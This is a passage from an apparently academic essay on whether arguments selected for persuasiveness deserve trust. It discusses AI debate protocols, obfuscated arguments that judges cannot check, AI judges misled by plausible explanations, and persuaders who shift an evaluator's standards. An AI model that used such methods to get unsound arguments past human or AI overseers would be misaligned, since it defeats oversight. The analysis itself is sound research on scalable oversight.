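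1. **She accepts arguments for true claims more often than arguments for false ones.** Suppose an investor reads arguments about whether a share will rise next month, and accepts 60 per cent of them whether or not it does. Her likelihood ratio is 1 before anyone selects anything.

2. **Few false claims have any argument within the producer's reach that she would accept.** A tax inspector may reject four out of five false explanations for an expense. But if the taxpayer can keep inventing explanations, and there is some story about nearly every dinner that she would believe, her good record with first explanations will not protect her.

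3. **Both facts hold for selected arguments as well as for ordinary ones.** For years, a journal's referee has caught invented data because the people who invented them made them too tidy. Then a fraudster tries out data on similar referees until he learns how much noise to add. Her record was real, but it described her performance against less skilful frauds.

4. **The persuader does not change her standards.** A juror starts a trial intending to convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. The prosecutor persuades her that "probably guilty" is enough, and she convicts on evidence she would have rejected that morning.

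*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studies a prosecutor of this kind, who argues over several rounds to convince a juror of a defendant's guilt. An auditor checks the prosecutor's text for named techniques, including misrepresentation. The auditor is told to judge whether the text uses the technique, not how persuasive it is in general. Such an audit could expose a prosecutor who misstates the standard of proof, but the juror may no longer notice anything wrong, because she would be judging his argument by the standard he gave her.

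All four conditions concern the truth of the conclusion. A model that solves every problem for itself and ignores the argument's reasoning could meet them and still accept unsound arguments. An evaluator's acceptance shows that an argument is sound only if the evaluator is also hard to convince with bad arguments for true claims.

### What an unlimited search can find

If the producer can search as long as he likes, the number of false claims for which some argument would convince the evaluator matters more than how well she judges a typical draft. Let t be the share of true claims for which he can find at least one argument she accepts, and f the same share for false claims. If he tries every argument within his reach, the likelihood ratio is t/f. It no longer matters whether she accepts one in five drafts for a false claim or one in a thousand, because he will keep going until he finds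 a draft she accepts.

Two evaluators can perform identically on first drafts but differ in reliability after a search for convincing arguments. Say each accepts 80 per cent of first drafts for true claims and 20 per cent for false ones. The first evaluator's mistakes depend on the wording, so enough redrafting will get any claim accepted. The second is always wrong about the same fifth of the false claims and never accepts any argument for the rest. If, as before, one claim in ten is true, and every true claim has some version that convinces them, then after an unlimited search a claim that the first evaluator accepts has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and one that the second accepts has a 36 per cent chance.

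Suppose that for 90 per cent of false claims, no argument within reach would convince the evaluator. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, at most 90 of those can pass. If all 100 true claims pass, the ratio is at least 10, and the probability that a claim she accepts is true is at least 100/190, or about 53 per cent.

| False claims with an argument she would accept | Likelihood ratio after unlimited search | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
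|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% |

Searching can still make the evaluator's acceptance less reliable. If she has a 20 per cent chance of accepting each draft that argues for one of the vulnerable tenth of false claims, she accepts 18 false claims and 80 true ones on first drafts. That means 82 per cent of the claims she accepts are true. At worst, an unlimited search lowers this share to 53 per cent.

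The table assumes that every true claim has an argument that would convince her. If only half of them do, and 10 per cent of false claims do, the ratio falls from 10 to 5. An evaluator who demands stricter arguments will miss some true claims because nobody can support them to her standard, but the trade-off is often worthwhile. If 50 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones can meet the stricter standard, the ratio is 50, and 85 per cent of the claims she accepts are true.

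f is hard to measure. An experimenter can estimate how often a judge accepts a single argument for a false claim by showing her a few hundred such arguments. But to learn how many false claims have no convincing argument, he would have to search for convincing arguments as hard as the producer does, and a failed search might only mean that he stopped too early.

Sometimes a proof checker provides a better way to know. This is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth and the program has no bugs, then no proof of a false statement can pass, so f is zero. A producer can then submit a trillion attempts without weakening the evidence that acceptance provides. The producer can still exploit a bug, or a formal statement that does not mean what its readers think. For instance, a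 theorem about "all numbers that satisfy the following conditions" is easy to prove if no number satisfies them.

A reader who accepts whatever seems plausible has no such guarantee. The graders in Sun and colleagues' experiment did little better than chance when a solution lacked an essential step, which is where a proof checker would stop. AI judges have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), judges assessed answers to questions about images. In one test, explanations that used persuasion techniques lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected to 77 per cent, and the share fell for 11 of the 14 judges. More persuasive rhetoric did not generally mislead them more. The judges did use the images as evidence, since replacing them with blank ones made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 comparisons.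 They fit the reply's second premise because good evidence was part of what convinced them, but they still accepted some wrong answers that came with plausible explanations.

Most careful readers fall somewhere between these judges and a proof checker. An economist can recompute a table, look up a reference and refuse to accept a conclusion until the author supplies a missing step. Rewording the argument might help its producer, but only with the parts she accepts because they sound right rather than checking them in these ways.

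### The persuader's own knowledge

Acceptance might also be linked to truth through the persuader, who often knows more than his listener. A lying witness has to invent details, keep them consistent and hope that nobody checks, so even someone who only wants to be believed may find it easier to describe what he saw. In that case, even a fairly incompetent listener will mostly hear the truth.

*Verification Required* (2026) describes a game that penalizes lying. A sender knows the true values of several attributes. A receiver does not, but has a limited budget for checking some of them before estimating them all. The sender scores points according to the receiver's final estimates. If a perfect check catches any lie in the sender's message, his persuasion score for that round falls to zero.

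How much the threat of a check deters the persuader depends on how much he would gain by telling the truth. Suppose that an honest message would earn him 50 points, an undetected lie 90, and a detected lie nothing. If the evaluator catches lies with probability p, lying earns him 90(1 − p) points on average, so honesty earns him more once p exceeds 44 per cent. But if the honest message would earn only 10 points, p must exceed 89 per cent. The threat therefore deters him least when the truth is most inconvenient for him, and it does not deter him from lying about claims she cannot check.

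The persuader's knowledge also fails to link persuasiveness to soundness if he cannot choose what to argue for. A salesman who earns commission on only one brand of boiler may know that another is better, but he earns no commission by saying so. The link also fails if the persuader is ignorant, as the charity's staff may have been about their school programme.

Even someone who knows a subject well and is arguing for a true conclusion may prefer an unsound argument. A dentist who wants a child to brush her teeth might find that a story about tiny worms works better than an explanation of bacteria and acid. His knowledge makes his advice more likely to be good, but his argument is still unsound.

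Some evidence suggests that a persuader's knowledge can affect whether he succeeds even when he doesn't choose which claim to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which language models argued for either true or false answers. The models succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 78 per cent with false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they conceded much more often when they had to argue for a false answer, and those that conceded usually failed to persuade. Concessions may therefore explain part of any advantage that true answers had. A developer who rewards a model only for winning discourages it from conceding, even when it has enough information to tell that it is wrong.

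## The view that arguments earn trust only when an opponent can attack them

The people who graded mathematics solutions for Sun and colleagues often failed to notice a missing step. Many would probably have seen the gap if somebody had pointed to it, because recognizing a flaw is usually easier than finding one. Some researchers hope to make use of this difference. They concede that an evaluator's competence is not enough against a producer who searches for arguments she will accept, but they think it may be enough if an opponent can show her what is wrong with the argument.

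This view applies only to arguments that are too long or too specialized for an evaluator to check in full. She doesn't need an opponent to test claims she can verify herself.

### A calculation with one wrong step

Suppose a contractor bills a town for a bridge. The total comes from 1,024 additions, each adding one item to a running total, and one of them is wrong by €40,000. The mayor has time to check only one addition. If she picks it at random, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error, however carefully she does the sum.

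A rival firm that wants the contract has the same papers and tells her to check addition 617. She finds that 9,412,300 plus 18,250 is not 9,470,550, and rejects the bill. The rival could not have won by challenging a correct addition, because she would have checked it and found no error.

The rival may know the total is wrong without comparing every line. It can then ask the contractor for the running total after addition 512. If that figure is right, the error is in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first. Ten such questions reduce 1,024 additions to one, and forty would be enough for a trillion. The mayor only has to keep track of which figures the two firms dispute and check the one addition that remains.

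Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a general procedure of this sort for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system told her the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. Neither has to defend a falsehood, since each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. It holds for the bridge, because the contractor has to defend 1,024 additions and the rival has to refute only one.

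An example in "AI Safety via Debate" shows why the judge should not stop as soon as she feels convinced. She asks where she should go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes two weeks. She might have felt sure after any of these statements. The debate should end when neither side expects to change her mind by saying more, so her conviction counts as evidence only if a capable opponent could not shake it.

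### What the analogy with complexity theory proves

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to ask how much an opponent could add in principle. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. H reads a question q and whatever the debaters have said, and answers yes or no.

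| What the judge hears | The answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) says yes | P |
| One argument, x | some x makes H(q, x) say yes | NP |
| An argument and one reply, y | some x makes H(q, x, y) say yes for every y | Σ₂P |
| A number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | the side arguing for yes can win against every line of reply | PSPACE |

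With no opponent, an answer passes if the judge would accept some argument for it. This is safe as long as her check cannot fail, as when she is given the factors of a large number and multiplies them. With an opponent, the argument must also survive every possible reply. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe it contains far more than NP, though nobody has proved it.

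The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many turns, yields the right answer. The board game Go shows why this is plausible. A beginner cannot tell whether an expert's opening move is good, but she can watch two experts finish the game and count the score.

The theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem and makes no mistake about the final step. Human judges may reject a correct step because they dislike the conclusion it supports. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If a lie agrees with what the judge believes, refuting it may require premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Irving and colleagues also doubt whether people can reliably check an inference full of unfamiliar technical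 terms, even when its logical form is simple.

Optimal play is an equally strong assumption, since it requires each debater to find the best possible statement no matter how much computation this takes. Real debaters have limits, and a much more capable one may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Two copies of the same AI model are evenly matched, but the only people who challenge a polished essay may be commenters less able than its author. Irving and colleagues therefore call their results analogies and leave the question of whether honesty wins in practice to experiments with judges.

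Some false claims also contain no single wrong step. Suppose someone simulates forty tosses of a fair coin and reports forty heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so an opponent who may challenge only one can't show that anything is wrong, even though the chance of forty heads is about one in a trillion. The halving method works for deterministic calculations, but Irving and colleagues found no general way to extend it to calculations that involve chance.

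### Why opposed interests can bring out the facts

Economists had studied a related question long before AI debate. Besides their result about a single interested party, Milgrom and Roberts considered decision-makers who are less sophisticated or less well informed. They found that competition between interested parties does not generally give such a decision-maker all the relevant information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. (The same holds if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.)

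Opposition between informed parties can make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication. Suppose two parties know all the facts and want opposite decisions, and the decision-maker takes whatever they show her at face value. If she is about to decide differently from how she would if she knew everything, her mistake helps one party and hurts the other, who can correct it by showing her the remaining facts. One of the parties therefore gains from disclosing more until she is going to decide as a fully informed person would. Two airlines that both want a new runway would not correct her in this way, because neither wants her to see an unfavorable noise survey.

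The urn experiment of Farina and colleagues had one sender. Suppose we add an opponent, so that two senders see the same ten balls. One wants the receiver to guess red, the other wants her to guess yellow, and each may show her one ball. About 65 per cent of the time, the ten balls include both an A and a D. The senders show these two, and she learns nothing, since both urns are equally likely to produce such a draw. If the senders may show as many balls as they like, one shows every A and B and the other shows every C and D. She then sees all ten balls and no longer has to guess what anyone held back.

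This works only because the senders cannot forge balls. If they could, one would produce ten As and the other ten Ds, and she would have no way to choose between them. Milgrom and Roberts assume verifiable information for this reason. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. An opponent can tell her which statements to verify, but she needs some other way to verify them.

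Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011) studies parties who begin with no private information and choose which investigations to run in front of a decision-maker. Each party can add to what the others reveal but cannot remove any of it. If any group of parties has strictly opposed interests, then under a technical condition on their payoffs, all the information is revealed in every equilibrium the model considers. Without such opposition, the parties may fail to coordinate, and competition can leave the decision-maker worse off than collusion would.

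Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a result by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) that when information is costly to gather, hiring two opposed advocates works better than hiring one unbiased investigator. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies conditions under which, if disclosure is costly, each party discloses less when the others disclose more, and an additional party can leave the decision-maker worse informed. For example, a critic may put off a check that would take a month, hoping that another critic will do it.

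### Flaws that neither side can find

In all these cases, the opponent has the fact that would expose the lie, or can work it out. The rival firm, for example, could compute the correct running total after addition 512. But in *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, so he knew that there was an error, but he could not say where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

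Their example uses large numbers. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, even when nobody can find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. He divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts separately that each one contains no factor. At least one of these assertions is false, and the honest debater can prove this by running a primality test. But to identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, and common encryption systems rely on this being infeasible. Halving the range doesn't help, because he can't tell whether a given half contains a factor.

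Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone for long, since the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. Their physics examples worried them more, because nothing about those arguments looked suspicious. An honest debater may also need a long argument that fails if any one of its many steps is wrong. His dishonest opponent can then insist that it contains an error he can't find, and the judge hears the same complaint as when an honest debater objects to a flawed argument but can't find the error.

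Checking a few steps at random barely helps a judge when a single false step can make a long argument fail. If one step in 1,000 is false, checking 20 gives her a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The flawed argument passes 98 per cent of the time and a sound one always passes, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.02. Random checking works much better on an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 steps would have to be false, 20 random checks would find at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust arguments that are either short enough or robust enough for random checking to work. They suspect that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

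Barnes and Christiano trace part of the difficulty to how experts know things. A dermatologist who has seen thousands of rashes may be right to be 90 per cent sure about one, yet be unable to justify the diagnosis in steps that a layperson could verify. Her skill at recognizing rashes may not help her find the mistake in someone else's long argument about the same rash. The theorem about PSPACE avoided such problems by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Without it, according to Barnes and Christiano, the judge can essentially trust only what an honest debater has the resources to verify.

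### Letting the opponent say how unsure he is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The opponent, an estimator called Bob, only says how probable each claim is, so the debate works like a series of bets.

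1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Alice starts with a reward that tends to be larger the better her answer fits his estimate.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She also breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
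4. The bet pays according to the gap between Bob's earlier probability and the one that his new estimates imply. Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with it.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judges it directly, and this judgement settles the last bet.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with five subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. In the older kind of debate, Bob must choose one subclaim to attack, so he has a 1 in 5 chance of picking the false one. If Alice repeats the trick at four levels, his chance of reaching the error is 1 in 625. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim an 80 per cent chance of being true and adds that they cannot all be true, so he can consistently keep his probability for the main claim near zero. If Alice bets that 80 per cent is too low for one subclaim, and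 a human then judges it, she gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 one time in five, which averages to zero. She could profit only if she knew something about where the flaw was, but in the proof Bob's strategy draws on Alice's own abilities.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest Alice with a suitable argument can secure a positive expected payoff however Bob plays. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob misstates the probabilities early and is caught later, he loses more than he gained. Second, if Alice is dishonest, Bob can keep her average payoff low using only moderately more computation than she does, even if her argument is obfuscated.

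An honest Alice can win only if she can answer every subclaim that her argument might lead to and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be mistaken before she lost her majority, so ρ is 4. If each favourable study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, her claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. In a chain of fifty steps that must all be correct, ρ is 50, so a 1 per cent chance of error in each step could give the conclusion up to a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

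The bridge calculation is such a chain. Each halving produces two subclaims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels, and Alice's guaranteed advantage shrinks by a factor of roughly 2¹⁰. It would take on the order of a thousand debates to see whether honesty is rewarded, which is no better than choosing additions at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims of this kind and use the betting procedure for less exact evidence. If Alice knows a correct argument but no stable one, the procedure rejects her argument because it cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated argument for a false claim.

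The guarantee against a dishonest Alice does not require stability, but it holds only on average over many questions, so the wrong side may win on any one of them. The bound on Bob's effort is multiplied by 8 for every subclaim in a round, which means by 64 for two subclaims and by about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its method for constructing one requires the true answers, so a developer would have to hope that training finds something similar. Finally, the human must judge the simple claims at the end correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem they have not solved.

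An earlier preprint on this subject had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Its mathematical argument had persuaded competent people before three of the authors found the mistake and repaired it.

### The evaluator and the opponent together

In the third-factor reply, the evaluator's competence was supposed to connect what convinces her with what is true. On the view discussed here, that connection depends on both her and the opponent. She no longer has to find an argument's flaws herself, but the opponent must be able to find them, and she must recognize them once he points them out.

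In the debunker's worst case, a producer has searched so long that every claim, true or false, comes with an argument that convinces the evaluator at first reading. Suppose that one claim in ten is true and that the arguments for true claims are sound. An opponent then attacks one step of each argument. If he has not found a real flaw, he attacks a good step, and the evaluator wrongly sides with him 10 per cent of the time.

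| Flawed arguments in which the opponent finds the flaw | Real flaws she recognizes when shown | Likelihood ratio | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 3.5 | 28% |
| 100% | 90% | 9.0 | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 1.8 | 17% |

Without any opponent, the probability would be 10 per cent. A perfect critic raises it to 50 per cent if the judge recognizes nine flaws in ten, but to only 17 per cent if the judge recognizes half of them. A critic who misses half the flaws does at least as well as that with the better judge.

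A producer who also tests his drafts against the opponent will keep the ones whose flaws the opponent misses, such as obfuscated arguments. So an opponent makes it harder, but not impossible, to find a flawed argument that convinces the evaluator.

An opponent can also protect the evaluator's standards. If a prosecutor misstates the standard of proof, the defence lawyer can ask the court to read out the correct rule. An opponent can also expose a bad argument that an evaluator might accept because she already believes its conclusion, which may be true. Whether he does so depends on how he is rewarded. A critic paid for each error he finds has a reason to report the flaw, but one who agrees with the conclusion may keep quiet.

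Even when no opponent is present, a reader can ask whether one has had the chance to attack the argument. If three rival laboratories have spent years trying to refute a result that threatens their funding, their failure is good evidence for it. But an essay may have gone unattacked only because nobody with a reason to attack it has read it.

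## Whether the reply may assume that the evaluator is competent

How strongly an evaluator's acceptance supports an argument depends on facts that few people know about themselves, such as how many false claims a persuader could talk them into, or how many flaws they would recognize if an opponent pointed them out. For many of the arguments that have convinced a reader, her only evidence that they were good is that they convinced her, so they can't help show that the arguments that convince her are usually good.

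### The charge of circularity

Street makes a similar charge against third-factor replies in ethics, such as Enoch's, which assumes that survival is good. Natural selection would have given people that belief whether or not it was true, so Street thinks a realist begs the question by using it to defend other moral beliefs. Klenk gives the example of someone who got all his beliefs about witches from the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual of 1486. He can't find out whether the manual is reliable by checking it against those beliefs.

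Realists answer that every defence of a belief-forming faculty is circular to some degree. Klenk suggests that someone who doubts her mathematics might calculate the 42nd decimal of pi and compare it with what she takes to be the right answer, 9, but she is still relying on mathematical beliefs. People also check their eyesight by looking at things. If circularity alone ruled out a defence, nobody could defend sight or arithmetic, and the debunker could not use the biology her argument depends on.

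She therefore has to explain why some circles are worse than others. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, does so with a story about Alex, who is warned that a colleague has spiked his coffee with a drug that makes half of those who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because there are geese in the field. Although he could trust his eyes before the warning without first proving them reliable, he can't now use what he sees to dismiss it. Under what Koon calls the independence requirement, when evidence casts doubt on a faculty, we must not rely on that faculty while we decide how far to trust it.

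Under calibrationism, a person's confidence should match her expected reliability. Suppose a reader finishes a selected essay 95 per cent sure of its conclusion, then learns that only 60 per cent of people who felt equally sure after similar essays were right. She should then be about 60 per cent confident. She can't exempt herself on the grounds that her essay was unusually clear, since the others presumably thought the same about theirs. Rereading it more slowly doesn't help much either, because she would be relying on the same judgement that the producer's drafts had to satisfy. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, similarly argues that careful moral reflection is not independent of the evolutionary influences it is supposed to correct.

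She doesn't have to prove her competence before she believes anything. Koon rejects the principle that we may trust a faculty only once we have independent evidence that it is reliable. Nobody could meet that standard for the five senses taken together. A faculty loses its default trust only if the independent evidence, on balance, suggests that it is unreliable. Koon credits the philosopher Katia Vavova with drawing this distinction clearly.

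Koon admits that the independence requirement is the least secure part of the case. On Thomas Kelly's rival "total evidence" view, the argument itself still counts alongside the facts about the reader's reliability. So if two people read selected arguments with the same history, the one whose argument is sound may be entitled to more confidence. This seems right for a reader who has really followed a valid proof, but it is little help to a reader who wants to know whether her own argument is the sound one.

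### Doubt without knowing the subject

A suspicious history may not be evidence of unreliability. Vavova objects that we can't tell whether we are likely to be mistaken about morality if we may assume nothing about what morality is like. To say that useful beliefs differ from true ones, we need some idea of which beliefs are true.

Koon replies with another story. A physicist gives Pete a clicking box and says that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then phones about the serial number and learns that the box is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, though he still has no idea what the fields are or whether they exist. Koon explains that things made for one job are usually useless for most others, just as a heart pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic.

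By the same reasoning, a reader who knows nothing about monetary policy has some reason to distrust an essay on it that somebody chose from thousands because it convinced people, even if she doesn't know which claims about the subject are false. But Koon presents the rule as a statistical generalization that more specific information can override. Tree bark evolved to protect the tree, so a random piece is unlikely to cure a headache. Willow bark, however, contains salicin, the compound from which aspirin was derived. An evaluator with independent evidence that what convinces her is mostly true is in a similar position to someone who knows about the salicin. Her position differs from the moral realist's only if she can have such evidence.

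### Explanation and coincidence

Some philosophers leave circularity aside and ask how a belief is connected with the fact it is about. Korman and Locke considered the principle that a person should give up a belief if she thinks it neither explains nor is explained by that fact. They rejected the principle because, although it would rule out third-factor replies, it would also forbid inferring smoke from fire. According to Killoren, they then relaxed it to require only some explanatory link with facts in the same domain. The belief about smoke from this chimney meets that requirement because past smoke from past chimneys explains it, but on many realist views no moral fact explains any moral belief.

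Killoren objects that what the principle rules out depends on what counts as a domain. If the distant future is a domain, nobody is entitled to believe that the sun will burn out in five billion years, since no fact about the distant future explains that belief. If wider domains are allowed, the realist can avoid the threat by choosing one that contains both the moral facts and the natural facts that make them true.

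The relaxed principle is too weak for persuasion. Facts about school attendance explain why readers believe the charity's appeal for a programme that does not work, but those readers are still wrong to believe it. A persuader who picks only true facts will usually satisfy the principle.

*Third-Factor Explanations in Epistemological Explanationism* (2024) defends a version that Korman and Locke rejected. On this version, a person may keep a belief if she is entitled to think either that the fact explains the belief or that something else explains both the fact and the belief. This suits the evaluator better because it concerns the particular claim rather than its general subject. But she still has to show what entitles her to think that one of these explanations holds.

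The most basic principles of ethics raise a further difficulty. A cat's pain can explain why it is wrong to set the cat alight. But if it is a basic principle that causing needless pain is wrong, no further fact makes that principle true, so no third factor can explain both the principle and our belief in it. A realist who has to give up the principle for that reason can hardly keep the judgements that depend on it. The difficulty affects an evaluator only when a selected argument rests on a premise of this kind. It does not arise for the charity's attendance figure, which she can trace to a school register.

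Bhogal, in *What's the Coincidence in Debunking?*, restates the debunking argument in a way that lets moral realists assume their moral beliefs are mostly true, since anyone explaining a correlation has to assume that it exists. Bhogal objects that the match between these beliefs and the moral facts would still be a coincidence even if something explained both. Two people toss fair coins in separate houses every day, and the coins always agree. The Big Bang is a common cause of all the tosses, but mentioning it doesn't make the agreement any less of a coincidence.

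In another of Bhogal's cases, a man's partner leaves him slips of paper saying which note a boy's ball has struck on a neighbour's piano. One day the ball hits a high A, bounces through his window and knocks an old slip onto his desk. The slip reads "it was an A", and he believes it. The ball explains both the note and his belief, yet he is right by coincidence. If a friend tells him she intends to go to a concert, and the next evening he believes she is there, her intention also explains both his belief and her being there, but it is no coincidence that he is right.

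The two cases differ partly in what would have happened if the truth had been otherwise. A friend who planned to stay at home would have said so, but the same slip might have fallen if the ball had struck a B. So if an evaluator is right, her competence makes this more than a coincidence only if the producer's search would probably have failed had the claim been false. Being good at judging arguments in general does not guarantee that. Bhogal concludes that realists have reason to give up either their realism or their confidence that moral beliefs match the truth. The evaluator has no theory of value to give up, so if she could be right only by coincidence, she should doubt that she is right.

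### Evidence from before the argument

Klenk examines Andrew Moon's proposal for using a suspect faculty without begging the question. In the example, a pill destroys the reasoning of 95 per cent of those who take it. Before taking it, a man hears from a trustworthy scientist that he is one of the immune 5 per cent. Moon thinks the man can go on trusting his reasoning afterwards, because he had the answer to the doubt before it arose. On the stricter of the two views Moon considers, the man must also keep the scientist's words consciously in mind, while on the looser one he need only be able to recall them.

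Klenk replies that the pill also distorts memory. Anton is immune and Bert is not, but both vividly remember a scientist telling them that they were immune. Nothing in their experience distinguishes the two cases. Only an outsider who knows the facts can tell that Anton's memory is reliable and Bert's is not, so Moon's solution works only if a person's justification can depend on facts he doesn't know. Klenk adds that the moral realist is worse off than either man, because if evolution distorted moral judgement, it distorted everybody's. There would then be no unaffected scientist to consult and no earlier time when people received good information.

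The evaluator has both of the things the realist lacks. The selected argument reached her on a particular date, and the producer may have tested his drafts on only a few kinds of people. Suppose an auditor graded 200 old company accounts in March and kept the marked results. In June, a promoter shows her a prospectus that he has tried out on other auditors. His search for a convincing prospectus can't have changed her March results, and she has them on record, so she doesn't have to rely on memory. Klenk notes that we can doubt one faculty and still rely on the others: a pill that damages only colour vision does not affect a person's memory of hearing that he is immune. The auditor needs her eyes and her arithmetic to read the marks, but the promoter has given her no reason to doubt those.

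### What a test can establish

Koon accepts that we can show a faculty is reliable even if its history is unpromising. Writing is too recent for people to have evolved to read, but anyone can write down a message and see whether a friend reads it back correctly. An examiner with an answer key can test an evaluator in much the same way, so part of the claim that she is competent doesn't depend on her opinion of herself, though ethics has no agreed answer key.

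The evaluator's test score is direct evidence only about arguments like those in the test. Suppose she rejects all 100 ordinary arguments for false claims. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, her true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. If a producer then writes 100 drafts for a false claim, and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of being accepted, there is a 95 per cent chance that she accepts at least one.

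| Ordinary arguments for false claims, all rejected | Highest error rate the result leaves open | Chance that one of 100 drafts then succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

These are worst cases, since her true error rate may be far lower and she may reject a premise that all the drafts share. But a perfect score on a test of ordinary length can't rule them out.

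A better test would use arguments selected for their power to convince. The examiner takes 100 false claims, has someone try 100 drafts of an argument for each on the evaluator's colleagues, and shows the evaluator only the most convincing draft for each claim. If she rejects all 100, this kind of search would probably convince her of no more than about 3 per cent of false claims. The test doesn't show that she would resist a more skilful persuader, or one who tries a million drafts.

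People mostly turn to arguments when they can't look up the answer, so the evaluator also has to extrapolate from questions with answer keys to questions without them. This is reasonable if both kinds of question require the same skill. Someone who reliably notices when a word changes meaning in an argument about chemistry will probably notice it in an argument about the origin of language. The extrapolation is less reasonable if she did well on the questions with answer keys because she already knew the answers, as the AI models that graded mathematics for Sun and colleagues often did.

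The examiner can reduce that risk by using questions that nobody can answer yet. For example, an economist could judge arguments in January about what inflation will be in December, and the examiner could score her verdicts at the end of the year. He can also check whether her accuracy changes with difficulty. If she judges 90 per cent of easy cases correctly, 75 per cent of moderate ones and 60 per cent of hard ones, she should expect less than her average of 75 per cent on questions harder than any in the test. But for questions that are never answered, she can only assume that the trend continues.

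### The debunking argument applied to itself

The debunking argument is itself convincing, and it may have reached its readers for that reason. Lecturers repeat arguments that hold a seminar's attention, and editors prefer papers that persuade referees. If selection for persuasiveness always means that conviction is no evidence of soundness, then readers convinced by the debunking argument should not treat their conviction as evidence that it is sound.

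Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, discusses a similar objection in ethics. Evolutionary debunkers rely on principles about what people ought to believe, and evolution may have shaped those principles too. Koon replies first that researchers know much less about how such principles evolved than about how morality did, so the parallel argument against the principles lacks evidence. But this reply may fail as researchers learn more. If they found, for example, that people's sense of what to believe evolved to help them agree with the rest of the tribe, a debunker could challenge that sense in the same way as morality.

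Koon's second reply concerns Eric, who reaches several moral conclusions, then learns that he had taken a drug that distorts all judgements about what people ought to do or believe, and decides to suspend those conclusions. An objector points out that this decision is also a judgement about what Eric ought to believe, so Eric can't trust it, and infers that he may keep his moral conclusions after all. Koon thinks this inference is plainly wrong, because a second reason for doubt doesn't cancel the first. Eric should suspend judgement about everything the drug affects.

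Self-application therefore works against a global claim, such as the claim that no argument selected for persuasiveness ever gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion. If a reader accepts that claim only because a selected argument for it convinced her, the claim implies that she has no reason to accept it. But as in Eric's case, this doesn't restore her confidence in the other selected arguments that convinced her.

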